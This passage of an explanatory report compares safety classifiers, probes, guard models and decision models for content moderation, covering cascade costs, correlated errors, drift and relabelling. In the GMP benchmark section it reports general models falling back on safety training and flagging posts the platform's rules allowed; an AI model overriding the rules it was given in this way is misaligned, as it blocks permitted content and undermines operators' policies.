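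Probes also have an advantage over guards when general models improve. A guard keeps its old base model until someone trains a new guard, but a lab that replaces its chatbot can fit a new probe to the new model's activations, often with the same labelled examples. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) refitted one simple kind of probe to nine models, using only ten pairs of examples, and the AUROC stayed between 0.948 and 0.962. On the same benchmark, Qwen3Guard scored 0.908 and a prompted general model of the same size scored 0.912.

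A small probe like this is easy to refit, but one that needs a million labelled passages takes more work, because the new model has to process all of them. Only someone who can read a model's activations can use a probe. A company that rents a closed model from another provider usually sees only the text, so it still has to choose between a separate guard and a prompted general model.

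## How do speed, cost and shared errors change the choice?

An operator can also use a specialized classifier and a general model together. In a cascade, a cheap classifier checks every message and passes only the suspicious ones to a more expensive model. Anthropic's production system works this way, using a probe to select which exchanges a larger classifier checks.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

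The small classifier scores each message. Messages that score below a threshold go through without another check. The large model examines the rest, and its verdict determines what happens to them.

average cost per message = c₁ + p × c₂

recall = r₁ × r₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs per message of the small classifier and the large model, and p is the share of messages the small classifier passes to the large model. The small classifier's recall is r₁, and r₂ is the large model's recall on the harmful messages that reach it.

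Suppose the small classifier costs 0.01 cents per message and the large model 1 cent. The small classifier sends 3% of messages to the large model, including 98% of all harmful ones, and the large model catches 95% of those. The average cost is 0.04 cents per message, so a million messages cost $400, compared with $10,000 if the large model read them all. The combined recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%.

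If 10,000 of the million messages are harmful, 9,800 of them reach the large model, which catches 9,310. The other 200 never reach it, so replacing it with a perfect model would raise recall only to 98%.

If the large model alone would catch 95% of all harmful messages, running it on everything would catch 190 more than the cascade and cost $9,600 more, or about $50 per extra harmful message caught.

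A cascade also raises fewer false alarms, because it flags a harmless message only if both models flag it. In the example, 20,200 harmless messages reach the large model. If it wrongly flags 2% of them, it raises about 400 false alarms, compared with 19,800 if it checked every message with the same error rate. The real reduction would be smaller, since the two models often wrongly flag the same messages. But even if the large model wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless messages that reached it, there would be only about 4,000 false alarms.

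When the small classifier is cheap, the cost of a cascade depends almost entirely on the share of cases it passes on. Meta (2026) describes a cascade for handling private data, in which simple rules settle about 85% of cases and a language model handles the remaining 15% at roughly 400 times the cost per case. By the formula, the language model accounts for 98% of the spending, and the cascade is only about 6.6 times cheaper than using the language model for everything. Making the rules cheaper would save almost nothing, but cutting the share passed on from 15% to 5% would save about two thirds. A classifier trained on a platform's own data can therefore pay for itself by being confident about more messages, even if it never makes a final decision.

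### Cascades at OpenAI and DoorDash

OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. For Safety Reasoner, the internal counterpart, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to assess. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes if it finds something unsafe. A late check is more useful against someone who keeps misusing an account than against a single dangerous answer, which the user may already have read. OpenAI hasn't published how much content the small classifiers pass on or how much harmful content they miss.

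*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how the delivery company DoorDash checks messages between customers and couriers before delivering them. The first version had three stages. A free moderation service, with its threshold set extremely low, cleared about 90% of messages. A fast, cheap language model then cleared nearly all the rest, leaving 0.2% for a slower and more precise model. The precise model scored each message from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content. If an abusive message from a customer scored at least 4 in two of these categories, the courier could cancel the order.

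After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points, which it used to train a small classifier. This classifier replaced both the free service and the fast language model, and it now settles 99.8% of messages by itself. Most messages take less than 0.3 seconds, while those that need the precise language model can take up to three seconds. The specialized classifier took over the high-volume part of the work from a general model because it was faster and cheaper.

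Pereira reports a 50% drop in incidents of low and medium severity since the launch. The comparison has no control group and reflects the whole system, including blocked messages and couriers' right to cancel, so it doesn't show how accurate the classifier is.

The published figures on how many messages the classifier passes on are hard to reconcile. Pereira's *SafeChat*, a 2026 conference talk about the same system, says "less than 10%" go to the language model and a small single-digit percentage are unsafe. If even 1% were unsafe and the classifier passed on only 0.2%, it would miss at least 80% of the unsafe messages. The two accounts presumably describe different versions or define "unsafe" differently. The difference affects cost because DoorDash handles more than 4 million messages a day. Passing on 0.2% means at least 8,000 daily calls to the language model, while 10% would mean at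 least 400,000.

The talk also gives an example of harmful messages missed at the first stage. Some abusive messages used abbreviations that the small classifier scored as safe, so they never reached the language model, whether or not it could have understood them. DoorDash learned of the problem from safety staff who handle complaints, then collected examples and retrained the classifier, which is now in its ninth version.

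Such gaps are easy to overlook if the language model supplies the training data. *After It Works*, QCon AI's summary of another DoorDash talk, describes training the cheap classifier on the language model's judgments. If the language model receives only the messages that the classifier passes on, its judgments can correct false alarms but not misses. To find the misses, someone has to check a sample of the cleared messages. In the worked example above, only 200 of 970,000 cleared messages are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 5,000, on average, to find one. Sampling messages that scored just below the threshold would be more efficient but would not find abbreviations that the classifier scored as obviously safe.

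### Decision models

In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, which it calls the first "System One" model, after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking. Most other companies call such systems decision models. These models accept written instructions, as general models do, but return only a choice, a score or a probability.

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, part of Jev's documentation, lists three types of question. Jev answers a Choice question with one option from a list, a Score question with a rating on a scale, and a Noul question with the probability that a statement is true. A moderator could supply a post and a policy and ask ten Noul questions at once, such as whether the post threatens someone. Jev evaluates each question separately, so one answer should not affect another.

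Decision models are fast because they don't generate text, which takes an ordinary language model another pass for each token. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives Jev's response time as 70 to 500 milliseconds, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for frontier language models. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. Almeida, who founded TypeSafe, acknowledges that the company can't prove this price isn't subsidized. Jev can still choose the wrong answer. Almeida's claim that it can't hallucinate means only that it can't return an answer outside the permitted list.

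The basic idea is older than Jev. Developers have long computed a guard model's score in one pass from the logits for "safe" and "unsafe". *CoPE* (2025) presented a classifier with 9 billion parameters that reads a policy and responds in under 200 milliseconds. Jev made the approach popular, and competitors soon followed. *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) describes Microsoft's competing model as built for classification, routing and verification.

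PolicyLM-1.7B, from the company Musubi, is a decision model made for moderation. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, explain that it reads a platform's policy and scores several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat. Platforms have relied on fixed classifiers for live chat because language models that write out an answer take seconds. According to Сизов (2026), in *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту*, Musubi designed the model to respond in under 50 milliseconds at about the cost of existing classifiers.

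A decision model can be specialized or general. Jev is general because TypeSafe trained it to make many kinds of decisions. PolicyLM is a specialized classifier, as is CoPE-B-S1, a decision model that the company Zentropi tuned for safety work. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) compares several models on "steerability", the company's measure of how well a model follows the rules it receives.

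| Model | Type | Steerability | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | General | 0.777 | $2.50 |
| CoPE-B-S1 | Specialized | 0.766 | $0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 0.724 | $0.03 |
| Jev 1.14 | General | 0.622 | $0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 0.516 | $5.00 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialized | 0.045 | $0.18 |

Zentropi designed the benchmark and sells the model that comes second, so the exact scores deserve some suspicion. Still, Llama Guard 4's near-zero score is consistent with its poor results under Bluesky's rules. gpt-oss-120b, an ordinary general model, costs less per input token than Jev, although a provider would also charge for any text it generates. General models were therefore becoming cheap enough for routine moderation even without the new format.

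### Jev and Laya against older classifiers

In October 2026, Mazzoni and Failla published an independent test, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They ran Jev and Laya, an open-source decision model, on five moderation datasets. They also ran Detoxify, a family of open classifiers trained to detect toxicity, on two of those datasets, OLID and HateXplain. OLID consists of tweets labelled offensive or not. They used only the HateXplain posts labelled offensive or normal.

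| System | OLID accuracy | OLID F1 | HateXplain accuracy | HateXplain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, question only | 74.4% | 66.1% | 59.8% | 65.5% |
| Jev, with five labelled examples | 73.5% | 63.3% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Laya, question only | 72.6% | 50.8% | 59.6% | 11.3% |
| Laya, with five labelled examples | 59.6% | 56.6% | 56.0% | 57.7% |
| Detoxify Multilingual | 81.0% | 65.7% | 57.6% | 56.7% |
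| Detoxify Original | 79.7% | 64.3% | 58.2% | 57.0% |

On OLID, Jev and Detoxify Multilingual have almost the same F1 but make different errors. We can calculate from the scores that, out of 14,046 tweets, Jev caught about 950 more offensive ones than Detoxify and wrongly flagged about 1,900 more harmless ones. Jev seems to be stricter rather than better at detecting offensive tweets, and a lower threshold might have made Detoxify behave much the same way.

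Jev's advantage on HateXplain is clearer. With five labelled examples, it caught about 700 more offensive posts than Detoxify Original and wrongly flagged about 400 fewer harmless ones. But those examples were the posts in the same dataset most similar to the one being classified, and Detoxify had no access to them. A small classifier fine-tuned on the same labels would have been a fairer comparison, and the study didn't include one.

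Jev did less well at applying written rules, the main reason to use a model that reads policies. HateModerate is a dataset for testing models against the 41 parts of Facebook's hate speech policy. Given only the policy, Jev flagged 98% of the sentences that violated it, but also roughly two thirds of those that didn't. It picked the correct part for only 28% of the violations. Adding five similar past decisions raised this to 54%.

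The Reddit dataset, PluRule, was harder still. For each comment, a system has to pick the community rule it breaks or answer "no rules broken". Half of the comments break a rule, so always answering "no rules broken" scores 50%. Jev scored 52% with the rules alone and 56% with past decisions added. GPT-5.2 scored 55% when given only the comment and at best 58% with more context. Jev came close to a much slower general model, but neither was good enough to enforce these rules unsupervised.

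Past decisions improved Jev's choice of rule in all of these comparisons. A platform that stops training classifiers can therefore still benefit from its labelled decisions, because a decision model can look up similar cases.

For a cascade, an operator also needs to know which answers to trust. Given five labelled examples, Jev was right on 86.7% of the text versions of ModerationBench's Bluesky posts. On the 72% of posts where it reported a confidence of at least 0.8, it was right 94.3% of the time. If an operator accepted those answers and sent the other 28% of posts to a perfect reviewer, the error rate would fall from 13.3% to about 4%, and all the remaining errors would be ones Jev made with high confidence.

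Laya's confidence was useless for this purpose, because Laya was right on 63.4% of the Bluesky posts where it was confident and on 66.0% overall. Jev's confidence also needs checking on each task. On comments from the six largest Reddit communities, Jev's confidence averaged 68% with the rules alone, but Jev was right only 56% of the time. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) explains that the confidence value summarizes how concentrated the probabilities are, so operators shouldn't read it as the chance of being right. They can still use it to decide what to pass on if they set the threshold using their own data.

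### Do decision models remove the cost advantage?

Decision models remove much of the cost advantage that guard models had over general ones, at least when the rules are short. At Jev's price, checking a million 50-token messages, each with a 50-token question, costs about $4, similar to what BELLS-O measured for Qwen3Guard in large batches.

Long policies change the calculation. Suppose a platform checks a 50-token message against ten policies of 1,000 tokens each.

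| Method | Tokens processed per message |
|---|---|
| One call for each policy | 10,500 |
| One call with all ten policies | 10,050 |
| One call, with the policies processed once and reused | About 50 |

Asking all the questions together saves little here, because the model still reads 10,000 tokens of rules. At Jev's listed price, one call per message would cost about $420 per million messages. A classifier trained on the rules reads only the message. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes software that processes a fixed set of policies once and reuses the result for every message, which would bring the cost of a policy-reading model close to that of a trained classifier. It also warns that answering several questions together can let one verdict influence another, and recommends rechecking low-confidence decisions separately.

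Even Jev becomes expensive at very large volumes. Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails every day. If each had 500 tokens, reading them with Jev would cost about $315,000 a day, or $115 million a year. A logistic regression or a probe would cost far less. Small, fixed classifiers should therefore stay cheaper where traffic is very heavy and the rules rarely change.

The fastest policy-reading models also have limits as judges. Baseten's *PolicyLM-1B*, the product page for a smaller relative of PolicyLM-1.7B, warns that changing one clause of a policy may not change the verdict. The policy and the message must also fit into 2,048 tokens together, which rules out a policy like Bluesky's, at about 3,000 words. The page recommends using the model for "Triage, not authority", and leaving decisions such as bans to a person or a stronger model. PolicyLM-1.7B may do better, but a model with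 these limits should be the first stage of a cascade.

The best measurement of a decision model used as a first filter comes from hiring. Jack & Jill, a talent marketplace, scores 6,000 candidates for each job and passes the top 2,000 to a second model. According to AI Engineer, TypeSafe reports that switching the first step from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to Jev cut the token cost per 1,000 candidates from about 76 cents to 9 cents. In a test covering 150 jobs, Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, and Gemini's kept 93.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. Jev was about as good as a small general model at an eighth of the price. It still dropped about 5% of the candidates the managers wanted, and a better second model could not recover them because it would never see them.

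### When two detectors miss the same things

An operator who worries more about misses than about cost can run two detectors on every message and flag whatever either one flags. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same messages. If each detector misses a share m of harmful messages, the share that both miss is:

m² + φ × m × (1 − m)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. Here φ is the correlation between the two detectors' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both detectors always miss the same messages.

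The next table applies the formula to two detectors that each miss 10%. A cascade flags a message only if both detectors flag it, so it misses anything that either one misses.

| Correlation between misses | Missed if either detector can flag | Missed if both must flag, as in a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors are harmful when two detectors work side by side, but they reduce misses in a cascade. A small classifier trained on a language model's judgments, as at DoorDash, will tend to miss what the language model would have missed anyway, so it is a good filter in front of that model but a poor backup for it.

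The BELLS-O results allow a rough estimate of this correlation for two good detectors. Of 1,100 harmful prompts, Qwen3Guard missed about 56 and gpt-oss-120b missed about 72. Gpt-oss-120b caught 23 of the prompts that Qwen3Guard missed, so both missed the other 33 or so. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 4 of the same prompts. The formula, adjusted for unequal miss rates, gives a correlation of about 0.49.

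This is a high correlation for a specialized classifier and a general model from different companies. Part of it probably comes from labelling errors. If the researchers labelled a harmless prompt as harmful, two accurate detectors would both appear to miss it. Some prompts are also harder than others for any system that reads text. The estimate covers only one pair of systems, so other pairs could be much more or less correlated.

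Detectors built on the same base model can also share false alarms. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) compares how strongly decision models recommend restricting requests about China and matched requests about other places. On a 100-point scale, the Perplexity and Cloudflare models, both built on Qwen, rated the requests about China 16 and 15.8 points higher, respectively. An OpenAI decision model showed almost no difference, and Google's showed a difference of 5.1 points.

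The security company Hirundo, which published these figures, also offers a fix, so it has an interest in finding a problem. But the fix supports its explanation, because it changes only the Qwen part of each model and reduced the difference by 46% to 82% in all 17 models the company patched. An operator who bought one detector from Perplexity and another from Cloudflare might take their agreement as independent confirmation, when both had the same bias from Qwen. Many guard models carry the same risk, since five of the eight guards in Omni-UBench were built on Qwen models.

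### The case for a detector of a different kind

A weak detector can be a better backup than a strong one if its errors are independent of the main detector's. Suppose the main detector misses 10% of harmful messages. If the backup also misses 10%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the main detector's, the two together miss 5.5%. If the backup misses 40% but its errors are independent, they miss 4%. This is the best argument for keeping an old specialized classifier after a general model has overtaken it on accuracy.

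Using two detectors also increases false alarms. If each detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and they seldom flag the same ones, together they flag nearly 4%. For a service with a million messages a day, that could mean almost 20,000 more false alarms a day. The operator can avoid most of them by raising the backup's threshold, but the backup will then catch fewer harmful messages. Another option is to have a reviewer check messages that only the backup flags, instead of blocking them.

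Specializing a detector does not by itself make it miss different things from a general model. The misses of Qwen3Guard, a specialized classifier, and gpt-oss-120b, a general model, overlapped heavily. Both are language models reading the same text. A backup is more likely to fail independently if it uses other evidence. A cleverly worded message does not change Gmail's record of the sender's past behaviour, and DoorDash's complaints revealed abbreviations that its classifier had missed. A word list can also help. Baseten recommends adding one to PolicyLM-1B if an operator needs to catch every slur, because the model can miss rare or disguised terms.

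Before paying for a backup, an operator can test it on the harmful messages that the main detector missed. A backup with high overall recall can still miss most of them. In BELLS-O, gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% of all harmful prompts but only about 41% of those that Qwen3Guard had missed.

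## Why do safety classifiers go out of date, and how can they be kept current?

A classifier with fixed weights gives the same text the same score for as long as anyone runs it. Its error rate can still rise, because that also depends on what people send and what the rules forbid. If x is a message, y its correct label and f(x) the classifier's verdict, then:

error rate = Σ P(x) × P(y ≠ f(x) | x)

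The sum runs over all possible messages. P(x) is how often message x occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct label for x.

The content can change, which alters P(x). Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 2% of familiar messages and 40% of messages about a new scam. When the scam makes up 1% of traffic, the overall error rate is 2.4%. If it grows to 20% of traffic, the error rate rises to 9.6%, even though the filter and the definition of spam haven't changed. The old SMS filters that missed most newer spam probably failed this way.

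The rules can also change, which alters P(y | x), the probability of a label given the text. If a gaming forum that banned insults decides to allow trash talk, the correct label for "you're trash at this game" changes from violating to allowed. A change in a word's meaning can also change the correct label, as when "Android" became an insult in Chinese.

A classifier's taxonomy may also lack a label for a harm. OpenAI's free moderation endpoint had this problem until the company added harm categories in a new version, described in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*.

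Finally, a classifier can go out of date because better base models appear. Its error rate stays the same, but operators could be using something better. OpenAI built the same new version on GPT-4o and reported higher accuracy, especially in languages other than English. Only about 5% of the training samples for the 2022 version were in those languages.

Policy prompting is meant to handle changed rules and new categories. It also makes it easier to switch to a better base model, because the same policy text can be given to any model. It helps little with new content unless the model already understands it or someone notices it and explains it in the prompt.

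### Does editing the policy work?

Two 2026 benchmarks test whether models follow rules that change. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the same 2,000 posts under four sets of rules. Each set allows anything it doesn't forbid, however offensive. The table gives the average F1 of six general models, first with the rules alone and then with two worked examples added.

| Setting | Forbidden | F1, rules only | F1, with examples |
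|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping reviews | All insults, immoral behaviour, hate about nationality or sexual orientation | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| News livestream | Hate about nationality, sexual orientation or religion, class discrimination, immoral behaviour | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Esports chat | Hate about sexual orientation or religion, insults about gender, disability discrimination | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Coding forum | All hate, prejudice about gender or nationality, insults about appearance | 0.45 | 0.53 |

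Dong and colleagues conclude that models fall back on their safety training when the rules permit something that sounds toxic. For example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged a jibe that a millennial couldn't deal with people in person, although the rules allowed prejudice about age.

However, some of the fall in F1 from 0.76 to 0.51 would appear even if the models applied the shopping and esports rules equally well, because F1 depends on the share of posts that break the rules. The shopping rules forbid every insult, the most common violation in the collection, while the esports rules cover only a few rarer violations.

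The scores also leave out two models that often gave no usable answer. Under three of the four sets of rules, gpt-oss-20b gave no usable answer for about 94% of the posts, and gpt-oss-120b for 38% to 46%. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Three of them also supplied most of the labels, which may inflate their scores.

The other benchmark, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), uses longer policies. It gives models 1,000 chatbot conversations and asks them to list every rule the chatbot broke. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all, and the third expresses similar rules in invented terms that the policy defines. An answer counts as an exact match only if the model lists all the broken rules and no others.

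| Model | Policy supplied | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | All at once | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | All at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

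Exact matching is strict because a model must get every rule right. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's scores would mean about 96% accuracy per rule on the first two policies and 94% on the third. Its drop from 54% to 35% could therefore come entirely from the longer list of rules. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's accuracy per rule falls from about 94% to 87% and then 83%, so it did have more trouble applying the harder policies, beyond the effect of having more rules.

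The specialized model did much better when it judged one rule at a time and saw only the relevant parts of the policy. When exceptions were included, its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. It could apply most of the rules but couldn't work out how they fit together from the full text. An operator can match exceptions to rules once, when the policy changes, but judging each rule separately takes about 29 checks per conversation instead of one.

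The models made different mistakes on each kind of policy. On policies with separate rules, they often matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the chatbot was rejecting the idea. On policies with exceptions, they relied on a phrase that seemed to trigger an exception and ignored context showing that the exception didn't apply. On policies with invented terms, GPT-5.5 sometimes listed a condition as a broken rule instead of using it to decide whether another rule applied.

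More reasoning helps mainly with complicated policies. On the policies with invented terms, GPT-5.5 scored 14.5 points higher at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, by a more lenient measure, but it gained very little on separate rules. In GMP, where the rules are simple, reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55.

General models wrote the SafePyramid conversations and policies and also voted on the labels. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of it. Even if only 1% of the labels were wrong, a perfect model could match them exactly on just 72% of the longest policies. The true scores may therefore be somewhat higher, but not by enough to make policy prompting reliable for rules with many exceptions or unfamiliar terms. An operator who edits a policy has to test the new version, just as they would test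 a retrained model.

### General models change too

A general model's knowledge stops at a cutoff date, so it can miss slang or scams that appeared later. Web search can help, as it did with new Chinese slang. In GMP, search raised Kimi K2's average F1 only from 0.53 to 0.55, but the posts came largely from older public datasets, which probably contained few terms the model didn't know.

Providers also withdraw and update their models, so an operator who rents one may have to switch to another, or can get a new version without asking for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

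The best measurement of how a new version affects decisions comes from peer review, not moderation. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), 20 general models rated machine learning conference submissions on a scale of 1 to 4, where 3 or 4 is a vote to accept. On a sample of about two dozen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept 82%, while Opus 5.5 voted to accept only 12%. Of the versions in between, Opus 4.7 accepted 46% of the papers, Opus 4.8 accepted 54% and Opus 5 accepted 17%. Opus 5.5 came out seven months after Opus 4.6. On a random sample of 183 papers, the share accepted fell by 52 percentage points between those two versions. Two versions of Gemini differed by 53 points on 60 papers.

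The versions agreed much better about which papers were stronger. On another 57 papers, the percentile ranks from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.73, although the shares they accepted differed by 44 points. Most of the change was therefore in strictness. Telling both models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't narrow the gap on the first sample, which grew from 68 points to 79.

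Guo traced part of the change to the critiques that the models wrote before rating a paper. After the critiques were rewritten to remove evaluative language, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6's. Similarly, a new version of a moderation model could identify more possible violations in each post and so flag more posts under the same policy.

An operator could correct such a shift with a new threshold, but only if the scores are fine-grained enough. The 20 models gave a score of 2 or 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, which leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold. A percentile or probability would be more useful than these scores.

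Operators also cannot assume that each new version will be stricter. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports on models scoring Brazilian exam essays on a 1,000-point scale. Severity shifted by 45 points between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, then by 133 points in the opposite direction between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

Specialized classifiers can shift in the same way when their owners retrain them, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint and warns users that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating. The test results in OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* date from the model's release in September 2024 and don't cover later datasets.

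A probe can fail when the underlying model changes. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, 2026) trained simple probes to detect toxicity, then perturbed the activations to simulate a model update. The probes' AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing, while their average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. An operator who monitored only confidence could easily have missed the failure.

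The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of a minor update. Sahoo and colleagues describe the disturbance as a turn of about 1 degree, but their formula for random noise gives about 30 degrees. They also caution that real updates may behave differently. Their advice to retrain probes after every model update is still sensible.

### Finding the rare harmful messages

Specialized and general classifiers therefore need much the same maintenance. The operator repeatedly samples live traffic, has people label it, and checks the classifier against both the new labels and a fixed reference set. If performance has dropped, the operator retrains the classifier or rewrites the policy, resets the threshold, and runs the old and new versions side by side before releasing the new one.

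The hardest part is often finding enough harmful messages to label. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its first moderation endpoint. In one sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm, so labelling 10,000 random prompts would yield about four examples.

OpenAI used active learning, in which the current classifier's scores help determine what people label next. The classifier scored a large random sample of traffic, and the team then picked some messages at random, some with high scores for a category of harm, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

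The researchers compared active learning with random sampling over three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 messages and sent about 2,000 to be labelled. About 40% of the messages chosen by active learning were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the messages chosen by active learning and 0.09% of the random ones, or about 37 examples per round instead of 2.

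As at DoorDash, choosing messages by score misses harm that the classifier confidently rates as safe. Deliberate attempts to fool the classifier can expose weaknesses that sampling doesn't. When OpenAI's staff tried this before a release, they found that a "#" sign raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets.

Training on labelled messages from live traffic greatly improved the classifier. When it was trained only on public data and 69,000 artificial examples, its average precision on OpenAI's traffic was 0.086 for self-harm and 0.551 for hate. Adding 60,000 labelled messages from that traffic raised those scores to 0.621 and 0.843. A likely reason is that OpenAI's users wrote much longer texts than those in public datasets, often with worked examples for the language model to imitate.

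The labels need maintenance too. For each category, Markov and colleagues audited 10 items that people had labelled harmful and 10 that the classifier scored above 50%. A random sample would have made agreement look excellent because nearly all the items would have been harmless. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They flagged items where a model disagreed with the existing label. If auditors found more than 30% of a sample of flagged items mislabelled, people relabelled all of the flagged items.

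### Revising the policy and releasing the change

A year later, OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) described a loop that changes the policy instead of the model. Experts write a policy and label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify the wording. They repeat this until they are satisfied.

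OpenAI said that this cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. According to Semafor's *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator*, the company found GPT-4 better than lightly trained moderators but worse than experienced ones. If the experts keep rewording a policy until GPT-4 agrees with them on a few dozen examples, the wording may suit only those examples. They need a second labelled set to test the wording on, which they don't look at while editing.

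More recent advice focuses on detecting changes in the model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends staying on one exact model version and keeping a set of items with agreed labels. It advises operators to rerun this set whenever the provider, version or settings change, and to return to the old version if reliability drops. *RADE* (2026) recommends also testing each update on fresh data.

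Using both sets helps locate a problem. If the score on the fixed set falls, the model or its settings must have changed, because the items and labels are the same. If only the score on fresh messages falls, the content has probably changed. If the rules change, someone has to relabel the fixed set before it is useful again.

*RADE* also gives a simple measure for comparing two versions, the share of messages on which they reach different outcomes:

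D = P(old verdict ≠ new verdict)

This can't tell an improvement from a deterioration, but it shows which messages people should review. For a classifier that only flags or allows, the two versions are right or wrong together wherever they agree. Reviewers can therefore estimate the change in accuracy from the disputed messages alone:

change in accuracy = D × (2q − 1)

Here q is the share of disputed messages on which reviewers side with the new version. Suppose the operator runs both versions on a million messages, with only the old one taking action, and they disagree on 5,000. If reviewers prefer the new verdict in 70% of a sample of these, the new version makes about 2,000 fewer errors, which raises accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The operator should also count newly flagged and newly allowed messages separately, because accuracy can rise while recall falls.

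A fair comparison requires setting both versions' thresholds so that they have the same false-positive rate on labelled harmless messages. Setting them so that both versions flag the same share of all messages is easier because it needs no labels, but it would cancel out a real improvement in recall or hide a real rise in abuse.

### How many new labels does retraining need?

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) reports a method Google developed to retrain classifiers with far fewer expert labels. The task is to find ads that break Google's rules, such as clickbait. A general model first labels a large collection of ads from a short prompt. Software then groups similar ads and finds pairs that are nearly alike but have different labels. Experts judge these pairs. Some of their labels are used for fine-tuning and the rest for testing,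 and the process repeats with the improved model.

Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The scores are kappas for agreement with experts.

| Model | Task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
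| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved considerably with a few hundred labels. The smaller one barely improved, though it did no worse with a tiny fraction of the data. Neither came close to the experts. These experiments used 220 to 400 times less training data. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production but gives no scores for.

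The experiment changed both who labelled the ads and which ads they labelled, so it can't separate the two effects. The crowd's labels were poor, with a kappa of only 0.41 against the experts on the harder task, and expert labels on randomly chosen ads might have produced much of the gain. The combined result is still what matters for maintenance. If a few hundred good labels are enough to teach a classifier a new rule, retraining may take little more work than properly testing a new prompt, which also needs expert labels.

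### When general models supply the labels

An operator can save even more human work by letting a general model label the whole training set. In 2023, OpenAI suggested an optional last step of training a much smaller model on GPT-4's decisions. Google likewise trained its ShieldGemma guards mainly on synthetic data, according to *ShieldGemma* (2024).

A small model can outperform the models that labeled its training data. Kath and colleagues review work by Horych, who used votes from three language models to assign 48,330 media bias labels. Classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as ones trained on expert labels, and scored 5% to 9% higher than the language models on a measure similar to kappa.

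This is possible because some of a teacher's mistakes are random. If a general model mislabels one in ten posts of a certain kind at random, the student can still learn the right answer from the other nine. But if the model always mislabels posts of that kind, the student learns to make the same mistake.

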